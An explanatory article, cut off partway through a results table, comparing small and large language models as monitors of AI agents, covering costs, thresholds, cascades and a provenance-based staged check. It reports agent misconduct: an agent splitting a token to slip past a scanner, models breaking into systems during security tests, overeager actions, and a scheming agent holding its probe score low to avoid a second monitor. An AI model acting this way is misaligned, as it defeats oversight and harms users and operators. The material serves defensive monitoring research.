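# Small and large language models as monitors of misaligned agents: what detection costs

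## What a monitor does and why its size matters

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by sending emails, editing files or moving money. A monitor is a second model that reads what the agent does and flags actions the user did not want. Each reading takes time and costs money, so people who run agents would like the monitor to be a small, cheap model. Researchers have spent much of 2025 and 2026 studying how much detection is lost by using one.

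*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent picks the wrong tool and prepares to pay him $30.

The agent works in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and writes either a message or a tool call, which is a short structured command. Here the command is "money_transfer", with a recipient and an amount filled in. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task. The full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory, or in many papers a "trace" or "transcript". A monitor that runs between the tool call and its execution can read both the request for money and the pending payment, and it can stop the payment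 and ask the user.

Spotting that mismatch takes little intelligence, so a small model seems plausible for the job. Other cases are harder. In another of She and colleagues' examples, the user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it, though declining it would have fitted the instruction just as well. To catch this, the monitor has to notice that the user never said whether to pay.

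### Two meanings of misalignment

Some researchers use "misalignment" to mean an honest misunderstanding, in which the agent misreads the user or assumes something the user never told it. Others use it to mean that an agent pursues an aim nobody gave it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a taxonomy and test suite, uses the second meaning and borrows its categories from a theory of why people commit fraud (pressure, opportunity and a way to rationalise the act). A misaligned action is any action that departs from what the user wanted or allowed, whether the agent misunderstood the user or pursued an aim of its own.

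Many real cases fall between a misunderstanding and a secret plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the monitor inside the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may overeagerly go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. Instructions planted in a file or web page may hijack it (prompt injection). Or it may have a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and attributes them partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

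The distinction matters because a monitor that catches one kind may fail on the other. An agent that has misread its instructions has no reason to hide anything, so its mistake is visible, whereas one trying to get round a restriction may pick steps that look ordinary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent faced with a scanner that blocked authentication tokens. The agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at runtime, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. A monitor that is good at comparing a request with a tool call might well fail to flag any single step.

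Honest errors are not always easy to catch, though. Anthropic describes overeager behaviour as tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to notice. Its monitor missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. Because the two sets also differ in size and in whether the actions were real, the gap can't be attributed to the kind of misbehaviour alone. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, also reports that different types of misaligned action pose different challenges for a monitor. Catching mistaken payments is therefore weak evidence that a small model would catch sabotage.

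### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor can fail by passing a misaligned case or by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of misaligned cases that it passes. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Many monitors give a suspicion score and flag everything that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses. The invented counts below are for a monitor that has scored 100 misaligned and 1,000 harmless trajectories from 1 (fine) to 5 (very suspicious).

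| Score | Misaligned cases with this score | Harmless cases with this score | Miss rate with the threshold here | False alarm rate with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 15 | 70 | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 5 | 700 | 0% | 100% |

With the threshold at 4, the monitor catches 70 of the 100 misaligned cases and raises 30 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches 15 more cases but adds 70 false alarms. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a monitor that better separates misaligned cases from the rest.

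AUC (area under the curve) measures that separation without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen misaligned case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The table holds 100,000 such pairs. The misaligned case scores higher in 89.4% of them and ties in 7.5%, which gives an AUC of 0.93. A perfect monitor would get 1 and random guessing would get 0.5. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99 on prompt injection, while monitors that looked for harmful content in the conversation scored 0.52 on the same attacks.

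AUC includes performance at thresholds nobody would use. Misaligned actions are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that one trajectory in 1,000 contains one, and the invented monitor reviews 100,000 trajectories with the threshold at 4. It catches 70 of the 100 misaligned trajectories and also flags about 3,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 44 is real. Somebody has to read the flagged trajectories, and in its alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic put its own manual reading at around 50 trajectories a week. This is why Pramod and colleagues also report recall with the false alarm rate held below 10%, though an operator with a large volume of traffic would probably want a much lower limit.

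### What "small" and "large" mean

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. A model with more parameters generally needs more computation for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write. Qwen-3.5-9B, the only openly available model among the eleven that She and colleagues tested, has about nine billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card. AI companies mostly don't publish the parameter counts of their commercial models, so people judge size by price per token and by names such as "mini", "flash-lite" and "haiku", which mark the cheaper models in a family.

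The cost of a verdict also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model writes out its working first, and providers bill that working as output, which usually costs more per token than input. With reasoning off, a monitor can reply with the single word "Aligned" or "Misaligned". A small model that reasons at length can therefore cost more than a large one that answers in a word.

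In She and colleagues' experiment, a single verdict cost an average of $0.003 across four commercial models. At that rate, a million verdicts would cost $3,000, or $11,000 with their more elaborate method, which cost $0.011 a case. But their test cases were only about two steps long, while agents that write software can run for hours. A company that runs millions of trajectories pays to monitor all of them, even though nearly all are harmless.

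A developer can spend less on monitoring by checking only a sample of its agents' traffic. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used a large model, Opus 4.6, to review its internal agent traffic. The monitor that read both the agent's inputs and its outputs covered a quarter of the tool-calling exchanges from the company's most common agent set-ups, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. A companion monitor that read only the outputs covered more. Anthropic did not explain the sampling, though cost is an obvious possible reason. A cheaper model could read all the traffic for the same money. Whether that is a better use of the money depends on how many misaligned actions the cheaper model would miss, compared with how many the sampling skips.

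### One verdict or several

The simplest monitor is a one-shot judge, which receives the trajectory and the proposed action and returns a verdict in a single model call. A multi-stage monitor makes several calls, but the literature uses "multi-stage" or "two-stage" for two designs with opposite effects on cost.

A staged check puts a different question about the same action at each stage. She and colleagues built one with three stages:

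- Does the chosen tool suit the task? The payment to Daniel fails here.
- Do the details of the call follow from what the user wrote or from earlier results? A call for $300 fails here if the user wrote $30.
- Does the context leave only one reasonable action? The model answers this without seeing what the agent proposed, so that it cannot simply talk itself into agreeing. Paying the request that the user wanted "handled" fails here.

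The check stops at the first failure. It took 3.6 model calls per case on average, because some stages need more than one call.

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a more expensive check only on what the first one flags. Anthropic's coding agent has a monitor of this kind. The model first answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it looks again and reasons before it decides. In the version Anthropic described, Sonnet 4.6 does both passes, so the saving comes from skipping the reasoning on the first pass. A cascade can also pair a small model with a large one.

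A staged check costs more to run than a cascade because of how each handles harmless actions, which make up most of the traffic. A harmless action has to pass every question in a staged check, but in a cascade it normally goes through only the cheap first check.

Staged checks and cascades also affect errors in opposite ways. A staged check flags an action if any one of its questions fails, so each extra question can catch more dangerous actions but also raise more false alarms. A cascade flags an action only if both checks flag it. The second check removes false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions, and it can't catch any that the first check missed. Anthropic therefore set its first check to flag actions readily.

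### Before the action or after the session

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each check. The staged check tested by She and colleagues took 7.5 seconds per case with Qwen-3.5-9B on their own graphics card and 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite over the network, so the delay depends on the hardware as well as the model. Operators reduce the delay by exempting low-risk actions. For example, Anthropic's coding agent reads files and edits code inside the user's project without calling the monitor. Such checks are now routine. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most Claude Code subscription plans would have one switched on. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, a human takes over the approvals.

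A monitor that reads the trajectory after the session can be large and slow because it delays nobody. It sees the whole trajectory and can work on a sample, but it cannot undo any harm. Pramod and colleagues describe a trajectory in which an agent sends phishing emails, harvests passwords and, at message 68, emails the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor that first flags the attack at message 71 would still count as a full success under AUC, even though the data are already gone. Anthropic learned something similar from its security tests. It had reviewed most of them only afterwards and on a sample of transcripts. After the break-ins, it added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs.

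OpenAI chose a point in between for an agent that works for very long stretches. After the split-token incident, it built a monitor that follows the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user. The monitor looks for what a sequence of actions is working toward, which a check on one action at a time can miss. It also has much more to read. If a monitor rereads the whole record at every step, a session twice as long costs roughly four times as much to monitor.

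## What monitoring costs, worked out on paper

That fourfold rise comes from the way providers bill. They charge for every token a model writes and every token it reads, even if it read the same token in an earlier call. Pramod and colleagues put the cost of monitoring one trajectory into a formula:

Cost = κ_in × Σ ℓ(V_t) + κ_out × N_s × Σ ℓ(o_t)

Each sum (Σ) runs over all the points t in the trajectory at which the operator calls the monitor. The other symbols are:

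- κ_in and κ_out: the prices of one input token and one output token.
- V_t: the part of the trajectory that the monitor reads at point t, such as the latest message or everything so far. ℓ(V_t) is its length in tokens.
- o_t: the monitor's reply, usually a short explanation and a score. ℓ(o_t) is its length in tokens.
- N_s: the number of replies that the operator averages to get one score.

N_s multiplies only the output, because a model can read the trajectory once and write several replies to it. Pramod and colleagues generated five replies at a time with most of the models they ran themselves. The provider of their two commercial models returned only one reply per call, so they used one. Five replies would have taken five calls, with the input billed each time.

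The formula leaves out the monitor's instructions, which the monitor reads at every call. They add little to the cost when a monitor reads a long trajectory once. But if the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and the monitor reads 1,000-token messages one at a time, the instructions double its input cost.

### Reading once and rereading

A trajectory of 50 messages, each 1,000 tokens long, contains 50,000 tokens. A monitor reads that many whether it reads each message once, on its own, or the whole trajectory once at the end. A monitor that rereads the whole trajectory so far each time a message arrives reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000, for a total of 1,275,000 tokens, about 25 times as many.

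How much this matters in dollars depends on the model. The cheapest model on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the company's most capable model at $8 and $40, and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows the same gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows what the input alone would cost at OpenAI's prices.

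| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once, or the whole trajectory once at the end | 50,000 | $0.005 | $0.40 |
| Everything so far, at each message | 1,275,000 | $0.13 | $10.20 |
| Everything so far, at each message, with prompt caching | 1,275,000 | $0.02 | $0.99 |

Even without caching, rereading the trajectory so far at every message with the small model costs a third as much as reading the full trajectory once with the large one. An operator with a fixed budget could therefore choose between a small monitor that checks every action before it runs and a large one that reads the trajectory after the session ends. Anthropic halves its prices for work submitted in batches, which makes the large monitor cheaper if its answer isn't needed immediately.

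These list prices differ by a factor of 80 between model tiers, whereas Pramod and colleagues describe a factor of roughly ten. Such figures go out of date quickly. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that GPT-6 Luna arrived in September 2026 at half its predecessor's price or less.

Prompt caching accounts for the last row of the table. The provider stores a processed form of text the model has already read, and charges much less for that text when the next call begins with it. In the example, 1,225,000 of the 1,275,000 tokens are repeats. For the large model, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for repeats and $10 per million to store new text, so the repeats cost $0.49 and the new text $0.50. Rereading everything then costs about two and a half times as much as reading it once, instead of 25 times. The cost still grows faster than the trajectory,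 but doubling the trajectory's length makes monitoring about three times as expensive, instead of four.

The saving is small if the monitor gets a freshly written summary at each step, because little text repeats. Stored text also expires, after five minutes on Anthropic's cheapest setting. If an agent spends ten minutes running tests after its fiftieth message, the operator would have to either pay $0.50 on Claude Fable 5.2 to store all 50,000 tokens again or pay a higher rate from the start to keep the text for an hour.

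Long trajectories can also trigger a higher price. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward that limit. If the trajectory has 150 messages instead of 50, the cost of rereading everything at each message without caching rises from $0.13 to $3.64, about 29 times as much for three times the length. Anyone choosing a small model to monitor agents that run for hours should probably check for a price increase like this first.

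The operator can also call the monitor less often. Calling it at every fifth message cuts the 1,275,000 tokens to 275,000, but up to four messages may then pass before the monitor checks them. Pramod and colleagues note that in practice such choices and the uneven lengths of real messages matter more than the worst-case growth.

### Paying for the monitor to reason

Output is a small part of the cost when the monitor's replies are short. Fifty replies of 100 tokens would add $0.0025 for GPT-6 Luna and $0.20 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Output becomes a larger part of the cost when the monitor reasons at length before giving a score.

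Pramod and colleagues measured how much this reasoning improved detection. They tested four families of monitor prompt, each with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, on trajectories in which a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. With Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an openly available Google model, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6 27B, it used 38 to 113 times as many and lowered AUC slightly in all four families. One prompt went from 235 output tokens per trajectory to 23,573. At GPT-6 Luna's output price, those 23,573 tokens would cost a little over a cent, more than twice the cost of having Luna read the 50-message trajectory once.

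The experiment covered one kind of attack, and the plain prompts already scored above 0.9 in most cases, leaving little room for improvement. It tested reasoning requested in the prompt, with Qwen's built-in thinking mode switched off. When Pramod and colleagues left that mode on, the model hit its output limit before giving a score. AUC on one prompt fell from 0.967 to 0.500, no better than guessing, while output rose from about 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per trajectory. They detected the failure by counting the distinct scores the monitor gave, which requires no labelled cases.

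### What a cascade saves and what it misses

A cascade reduces spending on the large model by using it on only part of the traffic. If the cheap check costs c1 per case, the expensive check costs c2, and the cheap check passes a share a of cases to the expensive one, the average cost per case is c1 + a × c2. With c1 = 1, c2 = 20 and a = 0.1, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, compared with 20 for running the expensive check on every case.

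If the large model costs 80 times as much as the small one, the same cascade costs 9 units instead of 80, and 8 of those 9 go to the large model. Halving the share that the small model passes on would save four units, while halving its price would save only half a unit. At this price, the small model's false alarm rate affects the total cost more than its price does, because nearly everything it passes on is harmless.

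A poor first check can lose most of the saving. In one of Pramod and colleagues' tests, a monitor that judged the conversation as a whole gave its top suspicion score to 63% of harmless trajectories. Used as the first stage of the cascade above, it would cut the cost only from 20 to 13.6. Those trajectories were unusually hard, since each contained a planted instruction that the agent had ignored. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but the operator still can't simply set a to 0.1.

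The cascade also catches fewer misaligned cases than a single stage would. If each stage catches 90% of the misaligned cases it sees, the first passes on 90 out of 100 and the second catches 81 of those. The miss rate rises from 10% for one stage to 19% for both.

That figure depends on how much the two monitors' errors overlap. The second model can only clear cases that the first has flagged, so the pair catches a case only when both models would catch it. If each would catch 90 of 100 cases on its own and both miss the same ten, the pair catches 90. If they miss entirely different cases, it catches 80. Overlapping misses therefore lose fewer cases here, though they would be a weakness if the operator wanted one model to catch what the other missed.

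The operator can recover some of the loss by making the first check more sensitive. For example, the hypothetical monitor that scored trajectories from 1 to 5 could screen them for a second monitor that catches 90% of the misaligned cases it sees, with the costs still at 1 and 20. Since misaligned cases are rare, the share of trajectories passed to the second monitor is close to the first monitor's false alarm rate.

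| First monitor's threshold | Share passed on | Average cost | Caught by the first monitor | Caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 1.6 | 70% | 63% |
| 3 | 10% | 3 | 85% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 7 | 95% | 85.5% |
| Second monitor reads everything | 100% | 20 | – | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 more than doubles the cost and catches nine more misaligned cases in every hundred. Whether that is worth the money depends on what else the operator could spend it on, such as intervening on more of the flagged cases.

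### Choosing when to call the second monitor

Hua and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as a single budgeting problem in *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025), taking the monitors and their prices as given. The operator decides when to call each monitor and when to intervene, for example by blocking an output, having another model edit it or sending it to a human. The aim is to intervene on as many misaligned outputs as possible without exceeding a fixed average cost per harmless output.

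They count only harmless outputs toward the budget because misaligned ones are rare and because false alarms make up much of the cost. Pramod and colleagues make a similar choice because an operator can measure a false alarm rate on ordinary harmless traffic without knowing how common misuse is.

A companion post, *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors*, goes through the method, which has five steps:

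1. Pick a plan for calling the monitors. For example, always run the cheap one, and call the expensive one only when the cheap score falls between two limits.
2. Work out what that plan spends on monitoring per harmless output. Subtract it from the budget and divide the remainder by the price of an intervention. The answer is the share of harmless outputs on which the operator can afford to intervene.
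3. Rank the possible scores by their likelihood ratio and intervene on the highest until the money runs out.
4. Measure the share of misaligned outputs this would catch in a labelled dataset.
5. Repeat for every plausible plan and keep the best.

The likelihood ratio in step 3 is the chance that a misaligned output gets a given score, divided by the chance that a harmless one does. For the invented monitor, 40% of misaligned outputs and 0.5% of harmless ones score 5, so the ratio is 80. It falls to 12 for a score of 4, about 2 for a score of 3 and 0.5 for a score of 2. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms catches the most misaligned outputs per false alarm by flagging the scores with the highest ratios first. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other rule catches more misaligned outputs at the same false alarm rate.

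With one monitor like this, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary threshold. It becomes useful with two monitors, when some outputs have one score and others have two, possibly on different scales, because the ratio puts all the outputs in one ranking.

For step 5, Hua and colleagues find that the budget makes it too difficult to derive a formula for the best limits, so they try every combination on a grid. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of monitors, but they consider the search manageable for two to four monitors, provided each extra monitor is called within a single unbroken range of scores. There are fewer plans to try if the operator has separate budgets for monitoring and intervening.

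### A worked case

The paper applies the method to two language models of different sizes. The post's example uses a different pair of monitors, with data from Parrack and colleagues. The cheap monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The expensive one is a black-box monitor, which reads only the model's text. In the example, the black-box monitor costs $1 per output, the probe costs $0.000001, and an intervention costs $20. The budget is $1 per harmless output.

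At these prices, running the black-box monitor on every output would use up the entire budget and leave nothing for interventions. The operator could instead use the probe alone and intervene on 5% of harmless outputs, or give up some of those interventions to pay for second opinions.

The best plan in the search calls the black-box monitor when the probe's score is between −0.01 and 2.18, which happens for 19.6% of harmless outputs and costs about $0.196 on average. The remaining $0.804 pays for interventions on 4% of harmless outputs. At that rate, the likelihood-ratio rule leads to interventions on 93.7% of misaligned outputs. Without the monitor calls, the budget would cover interventions on one more percentage point of harmless outputs, but the plan performs better with the calls.

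In this plan, an output with a very high probe score goes straight to intervention, while in an ordinary cascade the second monitor could still clear it. For the invented monitor with the first threshold at 3, intervening at once on every case that scores 5 and sending only scores of 3 and 4 to the second monitor catches 80.5% of misaligned cases, up from 76.5%. It also slightly reduces the number of calls to the second monitor, but the few harmless cases that score 5 become false alarms.

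The cutoff in the post's example is a log likelihood ratio of −0.32. Because this is negative, the operator intervenes on some outputs whose scores are slightly more typical of harmless outputs than of misaligned ones. This happens because the budget sets the cutoff, and the operator still has money left after acting on everything more suspicious.

### Where a real deployment may differ

The ranking depends on estimates of how harmless and misaligned outputs score. An operator can estimate the scores of harmless outputs well because there are many of them, but misaligned outputs are scarce, so the operator may have to rely on staged ones. If a real misaligned agent's outputs score differently from the staged ones, the ratios are wrong and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies to that agent.

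A reader of the post raised this problem in the comments, and added that a scheming model might adapt to the monitoring plan. An agent that kept its probe score below −0.01 would never face the second monitor. The reader also wanted to rule out a side effect of noisy estimates, in which the operator intervenes on one output but lets through another with higher scores. The recommendation in reply was to smooth the estimates more heavily in real use. In the example, this removed the irregularities and lowered detection only from 93.79% to 93.19%, but smoothing doesn't prevent an agent from changing its behaviour to avoid the second monitor.

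The reply describes both of those figures as in-sample, so they may overstate how well the method works. Pramod and colleagues checked for a similar effect by redrawing their calibration data 500 times. Choosing one threshold on the test data inflated recall by at most 0.002 in their main comparison. A search over many plans, with smoothed estimates for two monitors, can fit noise in the data more easily, so the inflation may be larger there. Pramod and colleagues also found that thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate flagged almost 11% of harmless trajectories. In the post's example, one extra percentage point of interventions would cost $0.20 on a budget of $1.

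Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on false alarms at any threshold. If a monitor gives its top score to 10% of harmless cases, the operator can't flag anything without accepting a false alarm rate of at least 10%. When Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of monitor design and attack type they examined with Gemma had no usable threshold. Averaging several replies gives finer scores. So does adding a probe, because its score isn't limited to whole numbers from 1 to 10.

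The method also judges each output once, but an agent's trajectory contains many outputs. If a monitor checks 50 actions and raises a false alarm on 4% of harmless ones, independently each time, 87% of harmless trajectories will contain at least one false alarm. To keep the rate for whole trajectories at 4%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08% per check. Real errors are probably not independent, since a monitor that wrongly flags one step of a task may well flag the next, so the true figure should be below 87%. Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the highest score in each trajectory.

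Finally, the post gives each monitor a fixed price per call, but the price of a monitor that rereads the trajectory rises as the agent works. Without caching, a call at the fiftieth message of the earlier example costs 50 times as much as a call at the first, $0.40 against $0.008 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Limits that suit the average call would therefore send too many late actions to the expensive monitor and too few early ones. An operator could run the search separately for short and long trajectories, but each search would then have fewer misaligned examples.

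## One experiment across eleven models: single verdict against staged checks

The cost estimates so far have taken each monitor's detection rate as given. She and colleagues measured detection for eleven models, from GPT-5 down to Qwen-3.5-9B. Each model judged the same trajectories both in a single verdict and through staged checks, so we can compare the benefit of a larger model with the benefit of better questions.

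### Tracing an action to its evidence

The staged check is called ProvenanceGuard. Provenance is the record of where something came from, and database engineers use it to trace an output back to the entries that produced it. ProvenanceGuard applies the idea to agents, treating an action as aligned if the monitor can trace it to the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier tool calls.

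They write this as three conditions on an action that uses tool t with parameters a. In the formulas, q is the user's request, d is the tool's documentation, and s is a subtask, a piece of work small enough for one tool call.

- The tool suits the task: SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q) ∧ RelevantTo(d, s). The documentation covers the tool, the subtask helps with the request, and the tool is relevant to the subtask.
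- The parameters have a source: CanAddress(d, a, s) ∧ ∀(p, v) ∈ a ∃e : DerivedFrom(p, v, e). The call would accomplish the subtask, and for every parameter p with value v there is a piece of evidence e from which v follows.
- There is only one reasonable reading: ¬∃(t′, a′) ≠ (t, a) : Admissible(t′, a′). No different action also meets the conditions on tool and parameters for the same subtask.

The evidence doesn't have to contain the exact value. In one of the paper's examples, a user owes two months of rent at $850 a month, which justifies a payment of $1,700. Suppose this user asks an agent to pay the landlord what is owed. The agent looks up the landlord in the user's contacts and proposes to transfer $1,700 with a short note. The monitor would handle the transfer as follows:

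1. The developer of the transfer tool has labelled it as one that changes the outside world, so the monitor checks the call. The contact lookup changed nothing and ran unchecked.
2. The agent's plan for this step is to pay the overdue rent. The model reads the tool's documentation and judges that a money transfer suits the plan.
3. The model decides which parameters should come from the context. The recipient and the amount should, but the agent is free to compose the note. In a further call, the model looks for evidence and finds the recipient in the contact entry and the amount in the request (2 × $850).
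4. The model reads the context again, this time without the proposed transfer, and looks for reasonable actions. If the contact entry lists one account, there is only one such action and the payment goes ahead. If it lists two and nothing shows which is current, a transfer to either would be reasonable, so the monitor blocks the payment until the user chooses.

A proposed transfer of $17,000 would fail at step 3, which saves the last call.

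Hiding the agent's action at step 4 keeps the model from justifying it or from searching for an alternative just to have an objection. But the model then never compares the agent's action with the ones it finds. If it finds exactly one reasonable action and the agent has proposed a different one, the proposal still passes, so the earlier checks have to catch plain mistakes.

Those earlier checks depend on the agent's plan. The $30 payment to Daniel fails under the formal definition because paying him does not contribute to a request for money. But in the program as She and colleagues describe it, the model judges only whether the tool suits the subtask in the plan. If the plan is "transfer money to Daniel", the payment could pass every check, because a transfer tool suits that subtask and both Daniel and the $30 appear in the request.

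They acknowledge that an action can pass because it fits a wrong plan. They decided against having the monitor draw up its own plan because this would take longer, and the monitor's plan might also be wrong or conflict with a sound plan from the agent.

### The monitors and the test sets

The experiment compared three monitors. The first, a one-shot judge, received the context, the proposed action and definitions of the three kinds of misalignment. The second also gave its verdict in one call, but its prompt told the model to trace the tool, the parameters and the interpretation of the request to their evidence. The third ran the full staged check. Comparing the second monitor with the other two gives an estimate of how much of the improvement comes from the criteria and how much from splitting them into stages.

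The first test set uses cases from *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), a test suite on which all 16 agents tested had safety scores below 60%. The researchers took the 188 cases in which an agent might call a tool without the information it needs. These requests are underspecified, meaning that they and their context leave more than one reasonable action open. GPT-5 played the agent and produced one trajectory per case. Two of the researchers labelled each trajectory independently. They disagreed on eight, discussed those, and removed six unsuitable cases, which left 148 misaligned trajectories and 34 aligned ones.

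The second set comes from *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which gave agents 690 tasks in a simulated office, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, with 26 tools and five databases. The best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. She and colleagues took GPT-4's trajectories and kept those involving tools that change something. They labelled a trajectory misaligned if any such change departed from the benchmark's expected sequence of actions. This gave them 62 misaligned trajectories and 326 "task-successful" ones, in which GPT-4 completed the task at least in part.

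Some of the WorkBench labels are probably wrong. Styles and Miller (2026) corrected the wording or the answer key of 56 tasks, 8% of the total, in *WorkBench Revisited*. In some, the instructions read "more than" while the answer key assumed "less than", so an agent that followed the instructions failed. When they reran GPT-4, it completed 49% of the tasks on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. Some of that gain came from clearer instructions and tool descriptions, so the gain does not measure the share of wrong labels.

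She and her colleagues submitted their paper about three months before the corrections came out, so their labels presumably contain the old errors. A monitor that correctly passes a trajectory wrongly labelled as misaligned would be scored as missing a misaligned action. With only 62 misaligned trajectories, six bad labels could shift a miss rate by almost ten percentage points.

The WorkBench test also uses mistakes made by an old agent. GPT-4 often sent information to the wrong email address because it imitated a placeholder in the tool's documentation. Styles and Miller found that current models almost never do this. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Claude Fable 5.

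The mistakes that remain are subtler. In one task, the user asked an agent to check whether a colleague, Dmitri, had overdue tasks and, if so, to book a meeting with him. Two tasks were due that day but none was overdue, and the agent booked the meeting anyway. The tool suits the plan and the meeting details come from the request, so to catch the mistake a monitor would have to detect that the condition was false. A good score on GPT-4's mistakes doesn't show that a monitor would catch this kind.

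### Better criteria or more stages

Each monitor judged every trajectory five times with each model. The table gives detection and interventions averaged over the eleven models. An intervention means that the monitor flagged the trajectory. The costs and token counts come from smaller groups of models.

| | One-shot judge | Single prompt with criteria | Staged check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified requests: misaligned cases missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
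| Underspecified requests: interventions on aligned cases | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: misaligned cases missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: interventions on successful cases | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
| Input tokens per case | 1,303 | 1,657 | 3,979 |
| Output tokens per case | 377 | 1,212 | 1,761 |
| Cost per case | $0.003 | $0.006 | $0.011 |

In an earlier version of the paper, She and colleagues tested ten models, excluding Qwen, and got slightly different averages. The miss rate on underspecified requests fell from 42.9% to 1.8% in that version.

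Most of the improvement in detection came from the criteria. On underspecified requests, adding them to a single prompt cut the miss rate by 29.6 percentage points, and splitting them into stages cut it by another 12.6. On WorkBench, adding the criteria cut the miss rate by 11.5 points, and splitting them into stages cut it by only another 2.2.

The criteria also more than tripled the models' output, while input rose by about a quarter, so some of the gain might come from extra reasoning. As one-shot judges, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote no reasoning, only a one-word answer. However, when Pramod and colleagues simply asked their monitors to reason step by step, detection barely changed. They used a different kind of attack, but their result suggests that most of the gain came from the criteria.

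On WorkBench, the main benefit of the stages was fewer interventions. Monitors given the criteria in a single prompt flagged 36.8% of successful trajectories, more than the one-shot judge did. The staged check flagged 13.0%, the lowest rate of the three methods for all eleven models. This is surprising because any one failed check blocks the action. She and colleagues attribute the lower rate to more precise judgements.

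Another possible reason is the filter that lets lookups run unchecked, which the paper describes as part of the staged check. If the other two monitors judged lookups too, they had more chances to raise a false alarm. In that case, an operator could get some of the same benefit by adding the filter to a one-shot judge.

Most of the one-shot judge's interventions on successful WorkBench trajectories are probably false alarms. Styles et al. describe the correct outcome of each task as unique and unambiguous, which would make any intervention on a successful trajectory a false alarm. She et al. point out that GPT-4 may have guessed correctly on an underspecified request, and by their definition the monitor should then intervene. But if such requests were common in WorkBench, we would expect the staged check to intervene most, because it is the best of the three at finding them, and it intervenes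 least.

On the underspecified set, the staged check had the highest average false alarm rate, although She and colleagues write in the paper's text that the single prompt with criteria did. Compared with the one-shot judge, the rate rose for eight of the eleven models, by an average of eight percentage points. They report that none of these increases is statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance with only 34 aligned trajectories, as they acknowledge. Even Gemini 3 Flash's increase, from 4.1% to 17.6%, was not significant after correction for testing eleven models. An operator who runs mostly harmless traffic should treat the effect on false alarms as unknown.

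### Which small models do well

The next table gives the results by model. Each cell lists the percentages for the one-shot judge, the single prompt with criteria and the staged check, in that order.

| Model | Underspecified: missed | Underspecified: interventions on aligned | WorkBench: missed | WorkBench: interventions on successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.3 / 11.5 / 2.6 | 1.2 / 4.7 / 7.1 | 2.3 / 1.9 / 7.4 | 45.2 / 49.5 / 13.2 |
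| GPT-5 mini | 38.0 / 12.3 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 / 11.2 | 13.9 / 10.3 / 2.9 | 37.3 / 44.4 / 14.2 |
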